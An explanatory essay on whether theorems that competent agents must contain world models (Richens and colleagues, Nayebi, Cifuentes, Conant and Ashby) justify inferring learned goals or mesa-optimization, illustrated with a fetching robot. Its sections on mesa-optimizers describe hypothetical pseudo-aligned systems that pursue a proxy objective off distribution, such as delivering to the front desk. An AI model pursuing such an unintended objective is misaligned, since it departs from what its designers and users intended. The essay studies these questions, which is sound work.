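# Whether world-model necessity results say anything about learned goals and mesa-optimization

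## What is being inferred from what?

World-model necessity results are theorems about what an agent must have learned in order to perform well. They state that any agent that reaches a given level of performance on a sufficiently varied set of tasks must contain information from which one could predict how its environment responds to its actions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the version at the centre of the current discussion, which applies to agents that carry out instructions over many steps.

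A separate literature, mostly in AI safety, is about whether a trained system contains anything that deserves to be called a goal and, if so, whether it is the goal its designers intended. The two subjects are connected because a world model is an obvious tool for planning, and planning requires a goal. Researchers disagree about whether the theorems justify inferring that a system has a goal from the fact that it has a world model.

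### A robot that fetches things

Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch objects in an office building. People send it requests as short descriptions, such as "the blue mug" or "the stapler, then the scissors", and the robot has to bring them the objects.

The *environment* is everything the robot acts on, together with the rules by which it changes. Richens and colleagues treat it as a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states (where the robot is, where each object is, which doors are open), a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. If a push opens the stockroom door seven times in ten, then 0.7 is one of the environment's *transition probabilities*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, given which the earlier history is irrelevant.

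The *policy* is the rule that takes the request and what the robot has observed so far, and returns the next action. The term doesn't specify how the robot implements the rule, so a neural network and an enormous table with a row for every situation have the same policy if they pick the same actions. This policy is *goal-conditioned* because the actions it returns depend on the request.

*Regret* is how far the robot falls short of the best possible performance on the same task. Richens and colleagues use a proportional version, the *failure rate* δ. On every goal in the set, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Suppose even a perfect robot could deliver the mug only 80% of the time, because the door sometimes jams for good. A robot that succeeds 72% of the time then has a failure rate of 0.1 on that request. The jammed door doesn't count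 against the robot, because the comparison is with the best achievable performance in that building.

The *training distribution* is the range of situations and requests used in training, and how often each came up. Here it might be a single building with dry floors and a few hundred objects, where every request happened to come from someone sitting at the front desk. Anything outside that range is *off distribution*. A *domain shift* is a change in how the environment works, such as a freshly waxed floor on which the wheels slip. A *task shift* is a change in what the robot has to achieve, such as a request to hide the mug rather than deliver it.

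The remaining term, *world model*, is used loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Researchers apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models of dynamics. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for any approximation of the transition probabilities whose error stays within a stated bound. An estimate of 0.68 for the stockroom door would qualify if the bound were 0.05. Even an accurate floor plan of where everything is now would not qualify, because it doesn't show what happens after a push.

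These theorems can be proved without examining the robot's internals. Richens and colleagues give a procedure that puts requests to the policy, records which actions it picks, and calculates transition probabilities from those choices. The policy "contains" a world model in the sense that this procedure works. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, rely on a similar sense when they count the bits of information that an optimal policy conveys about its environment, and they state that they make no claims about the form an internal model takes. So a robot could meet the conditions of the theorem, and satisfy its conclusion, without having any component that an engineer could identify as the map.

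### Mesa-optimizers and their objectives

The standard vocabulary for learned goals comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. This definition concerns the algorithm the system runs, so a system is not an optimizer merely because its behaviour brings some result about. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search, although the person who designed it did.

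Training a neural network is a search of this kind. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts the network's parameters step by step to improve its score on an objective that the programmers wrote. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*. They suggest that the trained network will sometimes run a search of its own. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, chosen as the opposite of "meta-optimizer", and the objective its search uses the *mesa-objective*. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that led to good scores in training, and no programmer writes it.

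*Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended.

The fetching robot shows how the inner problem can arise. Its reward comes from delivering an object to the person who asked for it. During training, everyone who asked was sitting at the front desk, so "take it to the requester" and "take it to the front desk" earned identical rewards. If someone on the third floor then asks for the mug, a robot that searches for plans to reach the requester will go upstairs, while one that searches for plans to reach the desk will competently carry the mug to the desk, where nobody is waiting. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of mazes in which every door is red, so training rewards an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things equally. They call a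 mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly elsewhere. They also note that an agent may fail to generalize at all, as the robot would if it got stuck on the stairs.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an observer would infer from watching the system act. Arguably every system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, which is optimal for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. So the fact that a goal fits a system's behaviour is only weak evidence that a goal inside the system is producing that behaviour.

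In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained why mechanism matters even though training mostly rewards behaviour. A network that runs a search and a network that applies a bundle of heuristics can act identically throughout training and differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on its *inductive biases*, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that score equally well. Reasoning about those biases requires knowing what the candidate solutions look like inside. This is a sensible reason to care about mechanism, but it creates a problem for using the 2025 theorem here. The theorem takes the policy as its only evidence about the agent, so its conclusions are the same for any two networks with the same policy.

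### Searching and steering

A system can reliably bring about an outcome without searching for it. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, written in response to the 2019 definition, distinguishes two things that people call optimization. A *selection* process can try many candidates and get feedback on the quality of each, and only its final pick matters. A *controller* gets one run through the world. It cannot take back a move, every move affects what it can do next, and it has to work with whatever its sensors report along the way. Demski's typical selection process is an algorithm that tests one set of network weights after another, and his typical controller is a heat-seeking missile.

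The fetching robot could be built either way. One version generates several routes to the stockroom, predicts how long each would take and follows the quickest. Another turns towards whichever corridor sign matches the request and backs off when its bumper touches something. The second version may get to the right room nearly as often, even though it never compares routes.

Demski arranges his examples by how agent-like they seem. Bottle caps have no real sensors or actuators. Thermostats correct deviations they detect, and one can imagine similar systems in which no single part stores the target. Plants are like very complicated thermostats that can do difficult things in difficult environments. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it, since it must play one game well and does so by examining many moves. The guided missile is the most relevant example for world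 models. It may use a simple world model to track its target and calculate its steering from explicit formulae, without searching over anything. Demski is not sure real missiles work this way, but if one does, it has a world model and lacks a "goal" as the 2019 definition uses the term.

In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski returned to two related terms. A *mesa-searcher* runs an internal search to help it achieve an objective. A *mesa-controller* is anything that steers effectively toward an objective, including mesa-searchers and cruder, thermostat-like strategies. He doubted that there is a sharp line between strategies that search and those that don't. He described a continuum that runs from brute-force enumeration of strategies to a plain lookup table, with heuristic search, iterative methods such as Newton's, direct calculation of the kind calculus allows,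 and decision trees in between. He also argued that the line may matter less than people think, because a searcher and a non-searching controller that are equally effective are equally worrying. Richard Ngo objected that this definition of "mesa-controller" includes any highly competent policy. Demski agreed and proposed adding the condition that the system not be wholly *myopic*, that is, concerned only with the immediate result of its output.

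The same essay suggests that the relevant property might instead be whether the system represents its objective separately from its world model and combines the two to act. Demski reasons that a system without a separate objective might misbehave in one situation, but there would be little reason to expect its misbehaviour in different situations to serve the same end.

### From competence to motive

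With these terms in place, the inference from performance to motivation runs as follows.

1. The agent is competent: it comes close to the best possible performance on a broad set of tasks.
2. So it contains a world model.
3. So it searches over that model, generating candidate plans and evaluating what the model predicts for each.
4. So it holds a goal that could be changed while its competence stayed intact.
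5. So it will pursue that goal off distribution.

The theorems show that competent agents must have a world model, given certain conditions on the environment and the tasks. Richens and colleagues prove this for agents with a low failure rate on every goal in a suitable set, while *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only a low average failure rate. The dispute is about the remaining steps of the inference.

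Part of the difficulty is that the steps in the chain concern different kinds of property. Competence and the pursuit of a goal in new conditions are *behavioural*, because they concern which actions follow which inputs. Search and a replaceable goal are *structural*, because they concern the computation that produces the actions. The world model of the theorems falls between the two. It is information recoverable from behaviour, but is easy to mistake for a working part of the computation. A lay summary of the 2025 result, *General agents need world models*, glosses it as "no capability without understanding", and "understanding" suggests much more than recoverable transition probabilities. In the more careful technical paper, Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

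In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth discusses a hoped-for stronger theorem, which would show that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world very probably has "an internal world-model and search process". He doesn't count the good regulator theorem as progress towards it, because that theorem shows only behavioural equivalence. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair added a representation of the agent's values to the list of parts, but conceded that there was not yet a conjecture to prove because most of the objects in it were still undefined.

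How far searching implies having a changeable goal depends on what one means by search. Wentworth's search process accepts any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan for the one it receives, so a system with such a part is *retargetable* almost by definition, since the same part can plan for a different goal. But a route-finder whose scoring rule can measure only distance to the front desk is also searching, and redirecting it would require rebuilding that rule.

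Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep optimizing its mesa-objective off distribution, since it computes its actions from that objective. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming search gives rise to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. The inference about what the agent knows is also weaker off distribution. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test, and the fetching robot's goals never tested the stairs. However, the last link does not depend on the middle ones. If Demski is right about controllers, a robot that never searches could still steer steadily to the wrong place in a new building.

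There are broadly three positions on the disputed steps. The first is that the theorems support expecting search and goals, because an agent that must model a complicated world can efficiently use that model to plan. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* reaches that conclusion from computational efficiency, and calls mesa-optimization the natural answer to any sufficiently difficult training objective.

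A more cautious position is that the results support the inference only with added assumptions. Altair's essay, for instance, limits the length of the agent's description to exclude giant lookup tables. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* allows that search may win out in environments such as randomized mazes, which offer few regularities to exploit.

The remaining position is that the theorems imply nothing about motivation. One can use the robot's policy to recover how doors respond to pushes, but two robots with the same information about the doors can deliver the mug to different people.

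## What do the theorems prove, and about which agents?

The oldest of these theorems is also the weakest. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system whose state varies at random and a *regulator* that observes the state and responds with an action. The state and action together determine an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's flight is part of the state, the hunter's aim is the response, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the *entropy* of the outcome. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. It does not depend on whether that outcome is good. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which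 is a perfect regulator by this measure.

The proof starts by supposing that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B, and that A is at least as common as B overall. If the regulator instead always chose the action that leads to A in that state, the distribution of outcomes would become more lopsided and its entropy would fall, so the original regulator cannot have been optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state. It could still choose randomly among actions that all lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as needlessly complex. For the regulators that remain, the action is a deterministic function of the state, and this function is the "model" of the title.

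A function can be constant, however. Suppose the task is to keep a room's brightness steady, and a shut blackout blind makes the room dark whatever the weather. A regulator that always keeps the blind shut reduces the entropy of the brightness to zero without any randomness, so it meets both of Conant and Ashby's conditions. Yet watching it would tell you nothing about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection and do not count a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model.

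Even this limited conclusion depends on exact optimality. The argument shows that any mixed behaviour could be improved, so it doesn't rule out mixed behaviour in a suboptimal regulator. Suppose the blind's controller opens it at random 1% of the time. The entropy of the outcome rises from zero to only about 0.08 bits, but the action is no longer a function of the weather. Low entropy still means that the brightness of the room is nearly predictable, but it doesn't establish how the regulator's actions relate to the weather.

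Researchers have tried to repair Conant and Ashby's theorem in several ways. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the state directly. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions under which an optimal regulator with nothing superfluous in it must build a model internally. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead ask how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully.

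Control engineers have a stricter result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established for linear systems in the 1970s (the usual citation is from 1976). If a feedback controller must bring an error to zero despite a disturbance, even when the engineer's figures for the machine are slightly off, it must reproduce within its own dynamics the process that generates the disturbance. For example, when a car with cruise control climbs a long, even hill, gravity pulls it back with a constant force, and the equation for a constant is that its rate of change is zero. The matching component is an *integrator*, which adds up the speed error over time, so its output stays constant while the error is zero. A controller that opens the throttle only in proportion to the current error needs some error to hold the throttle open, so the car settles a little below the set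 speed. With an integrator, the throttle keeps opening until it exactly offsets the hill. The principle does constrain what is inside the controller, but the "model" here is a copy of the disturbance's equation, and an integrator cannot predict what would happen if the driver turned the wheel. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so permissively that the term fits systems that don't use one.

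### The conditions of the 2025 theorem

Richens and colleagues avoid this objection by requiring a model to predict transitions, which a constant function cannot do. Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must always see which state the environment is in, and every state must be reachable from every other by some sequence of actions. A door that jams permanently, like the one that made the fetching robot miss some of its deliveries, violates this last condition because the robot can't return to the state in which the door works.

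Each goal in the theorem is made up of sub-goals. A sub-goal is a condition on the state and the agent's action that must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can be a single sequence of sub-goals, which the agent must achieve in order, or several alternative sequences, any of which satisfies the goal. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a faulty machine by a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent receives the goal as an input, so what the agent is trying to achieve is an assumption of the theorem.

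An agent qualifies if its failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less. Its policy may use the whole history of the episode, but it must be deterministic, which means that the same history and goal always lead to the same action. Write P for any one of the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate from the policy alone an estimate of P whose error is at most

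√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound holds for every transition in the environment. It shrinks as the agent gets more reliable and as it copes with deeper goals.

### Reading a probability off a choice

Take the fetching robot and the stockroom door, and suppose that a push opens the closed door with an unknown probability P. To find P, one gives the robot a peculiar kind of request. It must go to the closed door and push it, go back to the closed door and push again, and so on for m pushes. It can satisfy the request in either of two ways:

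- step left at the outset, and then have the door open on at most k of the m pushes;
- step right at the outset, and then have the door open on more than k of them.

The robot's first step commits it to one of two routes to success and has nothing to do with the door. Stepping left rules out the "more than k" route, and stepping right rules out the "at most k" route.

After that step, the robot has to push whenever it faces the closed door, and it can't influence whether a push works. It can always get back to the closed door, because every state is reachable and the request has no deadline. So the number of openings follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The robot's best chance of success on each route is therefore a binomial probability that depends only on P, m and k, and a robot that performs optimally must take the route with the better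 chance.

If we repeat the request with larger and larger k, the robot steps right at first, because the door will probably open more than k times, and steps left once k is large enough. It switches at the median number of openings, which is always within one of mP, so dividing the switching point by m gives an estimate of P. With ten pushes and P = 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Optimal opening step |
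|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left |

An optimal robot first steps left at k = 3, and 3 divided by 10 is exactly the right value of P. Nayebi's estimator subtracts half a step, because the switch falls somewhere between 2 and 3, and gives 0.25. Both answers involve some luck, because an optimal robot would make the same choice at every k for any P between about 0.26 and 0.355. No formula could narrow that range using these ten-push requests, but requests with more pushes would.

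An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but only within limits. If it steps left at some k, we can conclude only that the chance of "at most k" is at least (1 − δ) times the chance of "more than k". With δ = 0.1, the robot in the table still has to switch between 2 and 3. With δ = 0.5, it could go either way at k = 2 and k = 3, but the odds at k = 1 and k = 4 are still lopsided enough to force its choice, so the estimate must lie between 0.2 and 0.4. The general proof sets this kind of limit with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how far the switching point can be from mP.

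Each push adds two sub-goals (push the closed door, then find it open or still shut) and the first step adds one, so a goal with m pushes has depth n = 2m + 1. The ten-push request has depth 21.

### How tightly the bound holds the agent

For an agent with δ = 0.1 on all goals up to depth 51, which allows 25 pushes, the bound puts the estimate within about 0.105 of the true value if P = 0.5. If P = 0.01, the permitted error is about 0.021, which is twice the true value, so the estimate could be zero. The procedure would return zero for an optimal robot, because in 25 pushes an event with probability below about 0.027 will more likely than not never happen. The robot therefore steps left from the start, as it would if the event were impossible. If a push breaks the glass in the door one time in fifty, these requests don't show that the robot has any information about it. Richens and colleagues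 acknowledge that an agent with a finite goal depth or some failure rate need not learn rare transitions. For transitions that always or never happen, the bound is zero and the estimate is exact.

The error bound can be tight even for an agent that often fails, if the goals are deep enough. Suppose an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on every goal up to depth 2,001. For P = 0.5, the bound is 0.05, which is tighter than for the much more reliable agent with depth 51. For small δ and large n, the error scales roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

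The theorem is demanding because its assumption covers every goal within the depth limit. If the agent is certain to fail at even one goal that it could have achieved, δ is 1 and the bound is empty. The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the proof needs only one for each value of k for each transition. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also work.

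The theorem's guarantee covers agents that meet its condition on the stated goals. A robot does not meet that condition just by being excellent at fetching objects. It would also have to accept wagers on how often a door will open, and handle them competently. Some ordinary tasks provide the same sort of information because they involve comparing uncertain routes, as when the maintenance robot weighs a difficult repair against the search for an engineer. But anyone applying the theorem to a particular trained system still has to show that the system meets the condition on the stated goals.

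The estimates describe how the door actually behaves, which may differ from what the robot believes. Richens and colleagues also give a variant that recovers the agent's beliefs. If we assume that the agent is nearly optimal as judged by its own world model, the same procedure returns that model, including any mistakes.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The formula divides by zero at depth 1, which could mean that agents at that depth need no model or that the proof is too weak to recover it. Richens and colleagues settle the question with a second theorem, which covers *myopic* agents, whose goals all concern the state immediately after their first action. Even if a myopic agent is optimal on every such goal, its policy implies no bound on any individual transition probability.

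A myopic agent only needs to rank its actions. If the robot is asked to have the door open at the next step, it has to know that pushing works better than knocking. It would make the same choice whether pushing worked seven times in ten and knocking once, or pushing worked nine times in ten and knocking eight. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses environments in which all actions have identical effects. Every policy is optimal there, whatever the probabilities are, so knowing the policy doesn't help narrow down P. In the door example, though, the robot's preference for pushing rules out worlds in which knocking works better. So a myopic agent carries some comparative information about its environment, but not enough to predict how often the door opens.

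With deeper goals, the robot must choose between routes whose chances of success depend on P in different ways, and changing k moves the value of P at which the routes are equally good. Each choice is then a comparison of P with a known threshold. The 2025 proof gets all its information from such comparisons.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. This version replaces the alternatives "at most k" and "more than k" with a run of successes and a run of failures. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions.

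None of these agents met the theorem's condition. At every goal depth and every amount of experience, the agents failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked. Richens and colleagues measured each agent's competence by the greatest depth at which its average regret was 0.04. The mean error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error was 0.066 with goals of up to depth 10 and 0.034 with goals of up to depth 50, and it levelled off at about 0.031 from depth 200. For agents with only 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155 at any depth.

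The levelling off probably reflects the limits of the agents' models, since the agents were built to plan with a model estimated from their experience. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment did test whether it could recover the probabilities, but not whether a network without a built-in model acquires one. The experiment also supports the idea that low average regret may be enough to recover the probabilities in practice, even when worst-case regret is very high.

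### Agents that cope with changed environments

The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. An earlier theorem, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), keeps the objective fixed and varies the environment. It concerns what an agent must have learned if it still does well after a large range of domain shifts.

Suppose the fetching robot has to guess whether an office is occupied, and it can see from the corridor whether the light is on. In training, lit offices were usually occupied. This could be because people switch on the light when they arrive, or because they prefer to sit where a light is already on. Both explanations can produce the same training data. Then the building manager puts all the lights on a timer. The light is still as good a clue as before if it had been attracting people, but it is no longer a clue if people had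 been switching it on. A robot that guesses well after this change, and after enough others like it, must have information about which way the causation runs.

Richens and Everitt represent such information by a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. A shift is an intervention that resets a variable or transforms its value, or a random mixture of such interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has the optimal policy for every such shift, one can reconstruct from its policies the whole network of variables that affect its objective. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimal expected utility, one can reconstruct an approximation, which may omit arrows for weak causal influences and whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem holds for "almost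 all" environments, except for finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the payoff varies but never its average.

As in the later proof, Richens and Everitt look for the point at which a decision flips. They mix two interventions in varying proportions, obtain the agent's policy for each mixture, and find the proportion at which the best decision changes. These critical proportions determine the unknown probabilities and the arrows in the causal graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret after such shifts.

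The conditions are restrictive for a robot. The agent's decision must not influence the environment, so the result covers a guess about an office but not a push on a door. The objective must be known and fixed. The agent in effect has a separate policy for each shift, as if someone told it what had changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* credits Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to sequential problems, where actions do affect what follows.

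The 2024 and 2025 theorems together show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new tasks, as Richens and colleagues point out. The transition probabilities give the chance that the office will be lit and occupied at the next step, which is enough to plan perfectly as long as the building doesn't change. They do not in general determine whether the person's presence caused the light to be on or the reverse. So an agent could be optimal on every goal in its original environment and still lack the causal information it needs in an altered one.

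### Extensions in 2026

The 2025 theorem excludes agents that act partly at random or cannot see the full state, a group that includes most systems of practical interest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers both kinds of agents.

For random policies, the result requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin for its first step takes the better route half of the time, so its chance of success is always at least half the best possible, yet its behaviour reveals nothing about the door. Below that threshold, a random policy must take the better route more than half the time whenever the odds are lopsided enough, and one can look for the k at which its preferred route changes. The resulting bound is looser, at about 0.19 rather than 0.105 for depth 51, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5.

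The same bound holds under partial observability, even for an agent to which every state looks identical. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually complete all the pushes without noticing. Its only intelligent choice is the first one, for which it needs the probabilities and some arithmetic. Cifuentes adds that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The result therefore depends heavily on how the goals are worded, and both changes would bring the setting closer to real tasks.

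Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The ten-push request is shorthand for 1,024 sequences joined by "or", one for each possible pattern of successes and failures. Cifuentes needs only two alternatives per goal, such as "three openings in a row, or five failures in a row". For deterministic policies with δ below one half, the error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. The simpler goals make it harder to reject the conclusion by arguing that no real agent could understand the requests.

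Nayebi's average-case condition fits the way people measure trained systems and partly explains the 2025 experiment. The key step in the proof relates regret to the frequency of wrong bets. At k = 2 in the table, the wrong route succeeds with probability 0.383 and the right one with probability 0.617, so a wrong bet reduces the chance of success to 38% below the best achievable. An agent whose regret on that request is 0.05 can choose the wrong route only about 13% of the time. Adding up these frequencies over all values of k gives an estimate of P, and low average regret over all the requests gives a low average error over all the transitions.

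Unlike a worst-case guarantee, an average guarantee allows large errors about individual transitions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and an agent could be entirely wrong about one of them with hardly any effect on the average. Deeper goals don't fix this, because one term in Nayebi's bound is proportional to the average regret and doesn't depend on how many tries the goals contain.

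Nayebi handles partial observability differently from Cifuentes, by having the agent bet on what it will observe after a fixed series of actions. An agent with low average regret must then bet on the likelier result most of the time, except where the odds are close to even. These bets reveal less than a world model, because they show only whether a result's probability is above one half, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 produce the same bet. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments with different probabilities but identical optimal bets. Recovering the probabilities requires offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and then varying those odds.

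The theorem about memory concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a clear margin. For example, the robot might face the same closed door on two occasions, having seen someone lock it on only one of them. If its memory is in the same state both times, it must make the same bet, and it will be wrong at least once. So an agent with low enough regret on such pairs must remember whatever distinguishes them.

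*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* proves a related result for agents that have to work out which environment they are in. If two environments look the same at a state the agent must pass through, but require different actions there, then a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between them at that point. The paper's experiment uses a corridor that ends in a fork, where the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without notice in some episodes. An agent without memory can succeed at most half of the time. The memoryless network succeeded only 19% of the time, because contradictory training signals disrupted its learning. Networks with some form of memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time. When these networks first reached the fork, a simple classifier reading their internal state could not tell which controls were in force. After they had tried one arm and come back, it was right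 at least 97% of the time.

Such a separation could be a single bit of memory that records whether the controls are swapped, with no prediction of where a move will lead. Another theorem in the paper shows that one can decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory, but only if the memory already suffices to predict the value of each action for a set of probe goals. The paper defines these probe goals so that their values are averages over the next state. A memory that predicts these values therefore contains one-step predictions almost by definition, so the result follows mostly from the added condition.

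## Do the theorems derive the agent's goal or assume it?

The theorems assume the agent's goal rather than derive it. Richens and colleagues take the goal as given and derive a set of transition probabilities. The other necessity theorems also assume goals, but of different kinds.

### The triangle of goal, policy and model

Richens and colleagues present their 2025 theorem as the missing case in a set of three problems, each of which derives a goal, a policy or a world model from the other two. Planning starts from a model and a goal and finds a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy and a model and finds a goal, usually in the form of a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or action. The theorem starts from a policy and a goal and finds a model.

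The last two are easy to recognize in the fetching robot's office. Someone who knows how the doors behave and sees the robot heading for the kitchen can guess that it is after the mug. If they already know it is after the mug and see it take the long way round, they can guess that the short way has a bad door.

The estimate of how often the door opens is reliable only if we know the robot's goal. In the ten-push request, stepping left is a bet that the door will open at most k times. If the door opens three times in ten, an optimal robot first steps left at k = 3. But if a fault in training made the robot try to satisfy every request with failed pushes instead of openings, it would expect seven failures in ten and first step left at k = 7, so the procedure would return 0.7. An obedient robot whose door opens seven times in ten would make exactly the same choices on every request of this kind.

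Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to the faulty robot, because the robot does very badly on some of the requests. At k = 6 it takes a route with about a 1% chance of success when the other route has about a 99% chance. But an observer can't tell this from the robot's choices alone, without watching the door or already knowing how it behaves.

Using the theorem to extract a model, then applying inverse reinforcement learning to that model and the policy, only gives back the goal that was assumed at the start. In the case of the faulty robot, doors in the extracted model open seven times in ten, and given that model, the robot chooses as a robot that wants openings would. The model and the inferred goal are both wrong, even though they are consistent with each other.

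Even with a correct model, inverse reinforcement learning does not single out a goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest reason, which is that a reward function with the same value everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one that the observer happened to see. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a larger family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Pick any number for each state, and at each step pay the agent the discounted number of the state it enters minus the number of the state it leaves. In the long run these payments cancel, except for an amount that depends only on where the agent started, so the best policy stays the same. (Rewards that agree in one environment may still recommend different behaviour in another.)

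The problem is harder if the observer knows neither the reward nor the agent's beliefs. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 2,081 unknown numbers behind the policy, but the policy itself contains only 80. Researchers make progress on such problems by assuming some of the unknowns. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that recovered servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The study could do this because it is reasonable, for this purpose, to assume that a server wants only to win the game. It also restricted the form the beliefs could take. Like the 2025 theorem, the study assumes the goal and uses behavior to recover what the agent believes about its environment. If some players were also protecting a sore shoulder, the estimates of their beliefs would be wrong.

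Observing an agent in two environments can resolve part of the ambiguity about its rewards. Rawat and Rust report a proof that this identifies the rewards up to a constant, provided the environments' transition probabilities are known and differ enough. Richens and colleagues point out the symmetry with their own 2025 theorem, which needs the agent's policy for several known goals to determine one fixed environment. A researcher who wanted to find the goal would therefore hold it fixed and vary a known environment.

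The triangle also leaves out an assumption about how the agent turns a goal and a model into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the behavioural model, and notes that most work in the field assumes, for example, that the agent discounts the future exponentially. The assumption matters because a robot that is as good as possible at opening doors behaves the same as one that wants them shut but is as bad as possible at getting its way. The bound on the failure rate in the 2025 theorem excludes the second robot, but that bound is also a premise.

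The 2024 theorem on changed environments likewise assumes a known utility function, and it excludes task shifts. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for *any* utility function that depends on the variables in the model. For example, the model recovered from the robot that guesses whether offices are occupied would be just as useful to a burglar. This is much of what makes such models valuable, but it also means one cannot tell from the model which utility function the agent has.

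Related work often takes the utility as given too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from an agent's decisions and the utility they earned, and still finds that these only partly determine what the agent will do in new environments, because the observer doesn't know the agent's world model.

### Three meanings of "goal"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "goal", which can mean an instruction the agent receives, such as "the stapler, then the scissors"; a utility function an observer fits to the agent's behaviour, like the behavioural objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization*; or an objective represented inside the agent, like a mesa-objective.

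The goal an agent is given, the goal an observer infers from its behaviour, and any goal it represents internally can all differ. Suppose a robot is instructed to bring a mug to whoever asked for it, but every request in training came from the front desk. An observer could explain its behaviour equally well as delivering to the requester or delivering to the desk. Internally, the robot might represent either target, or nothing that could be called an objective.

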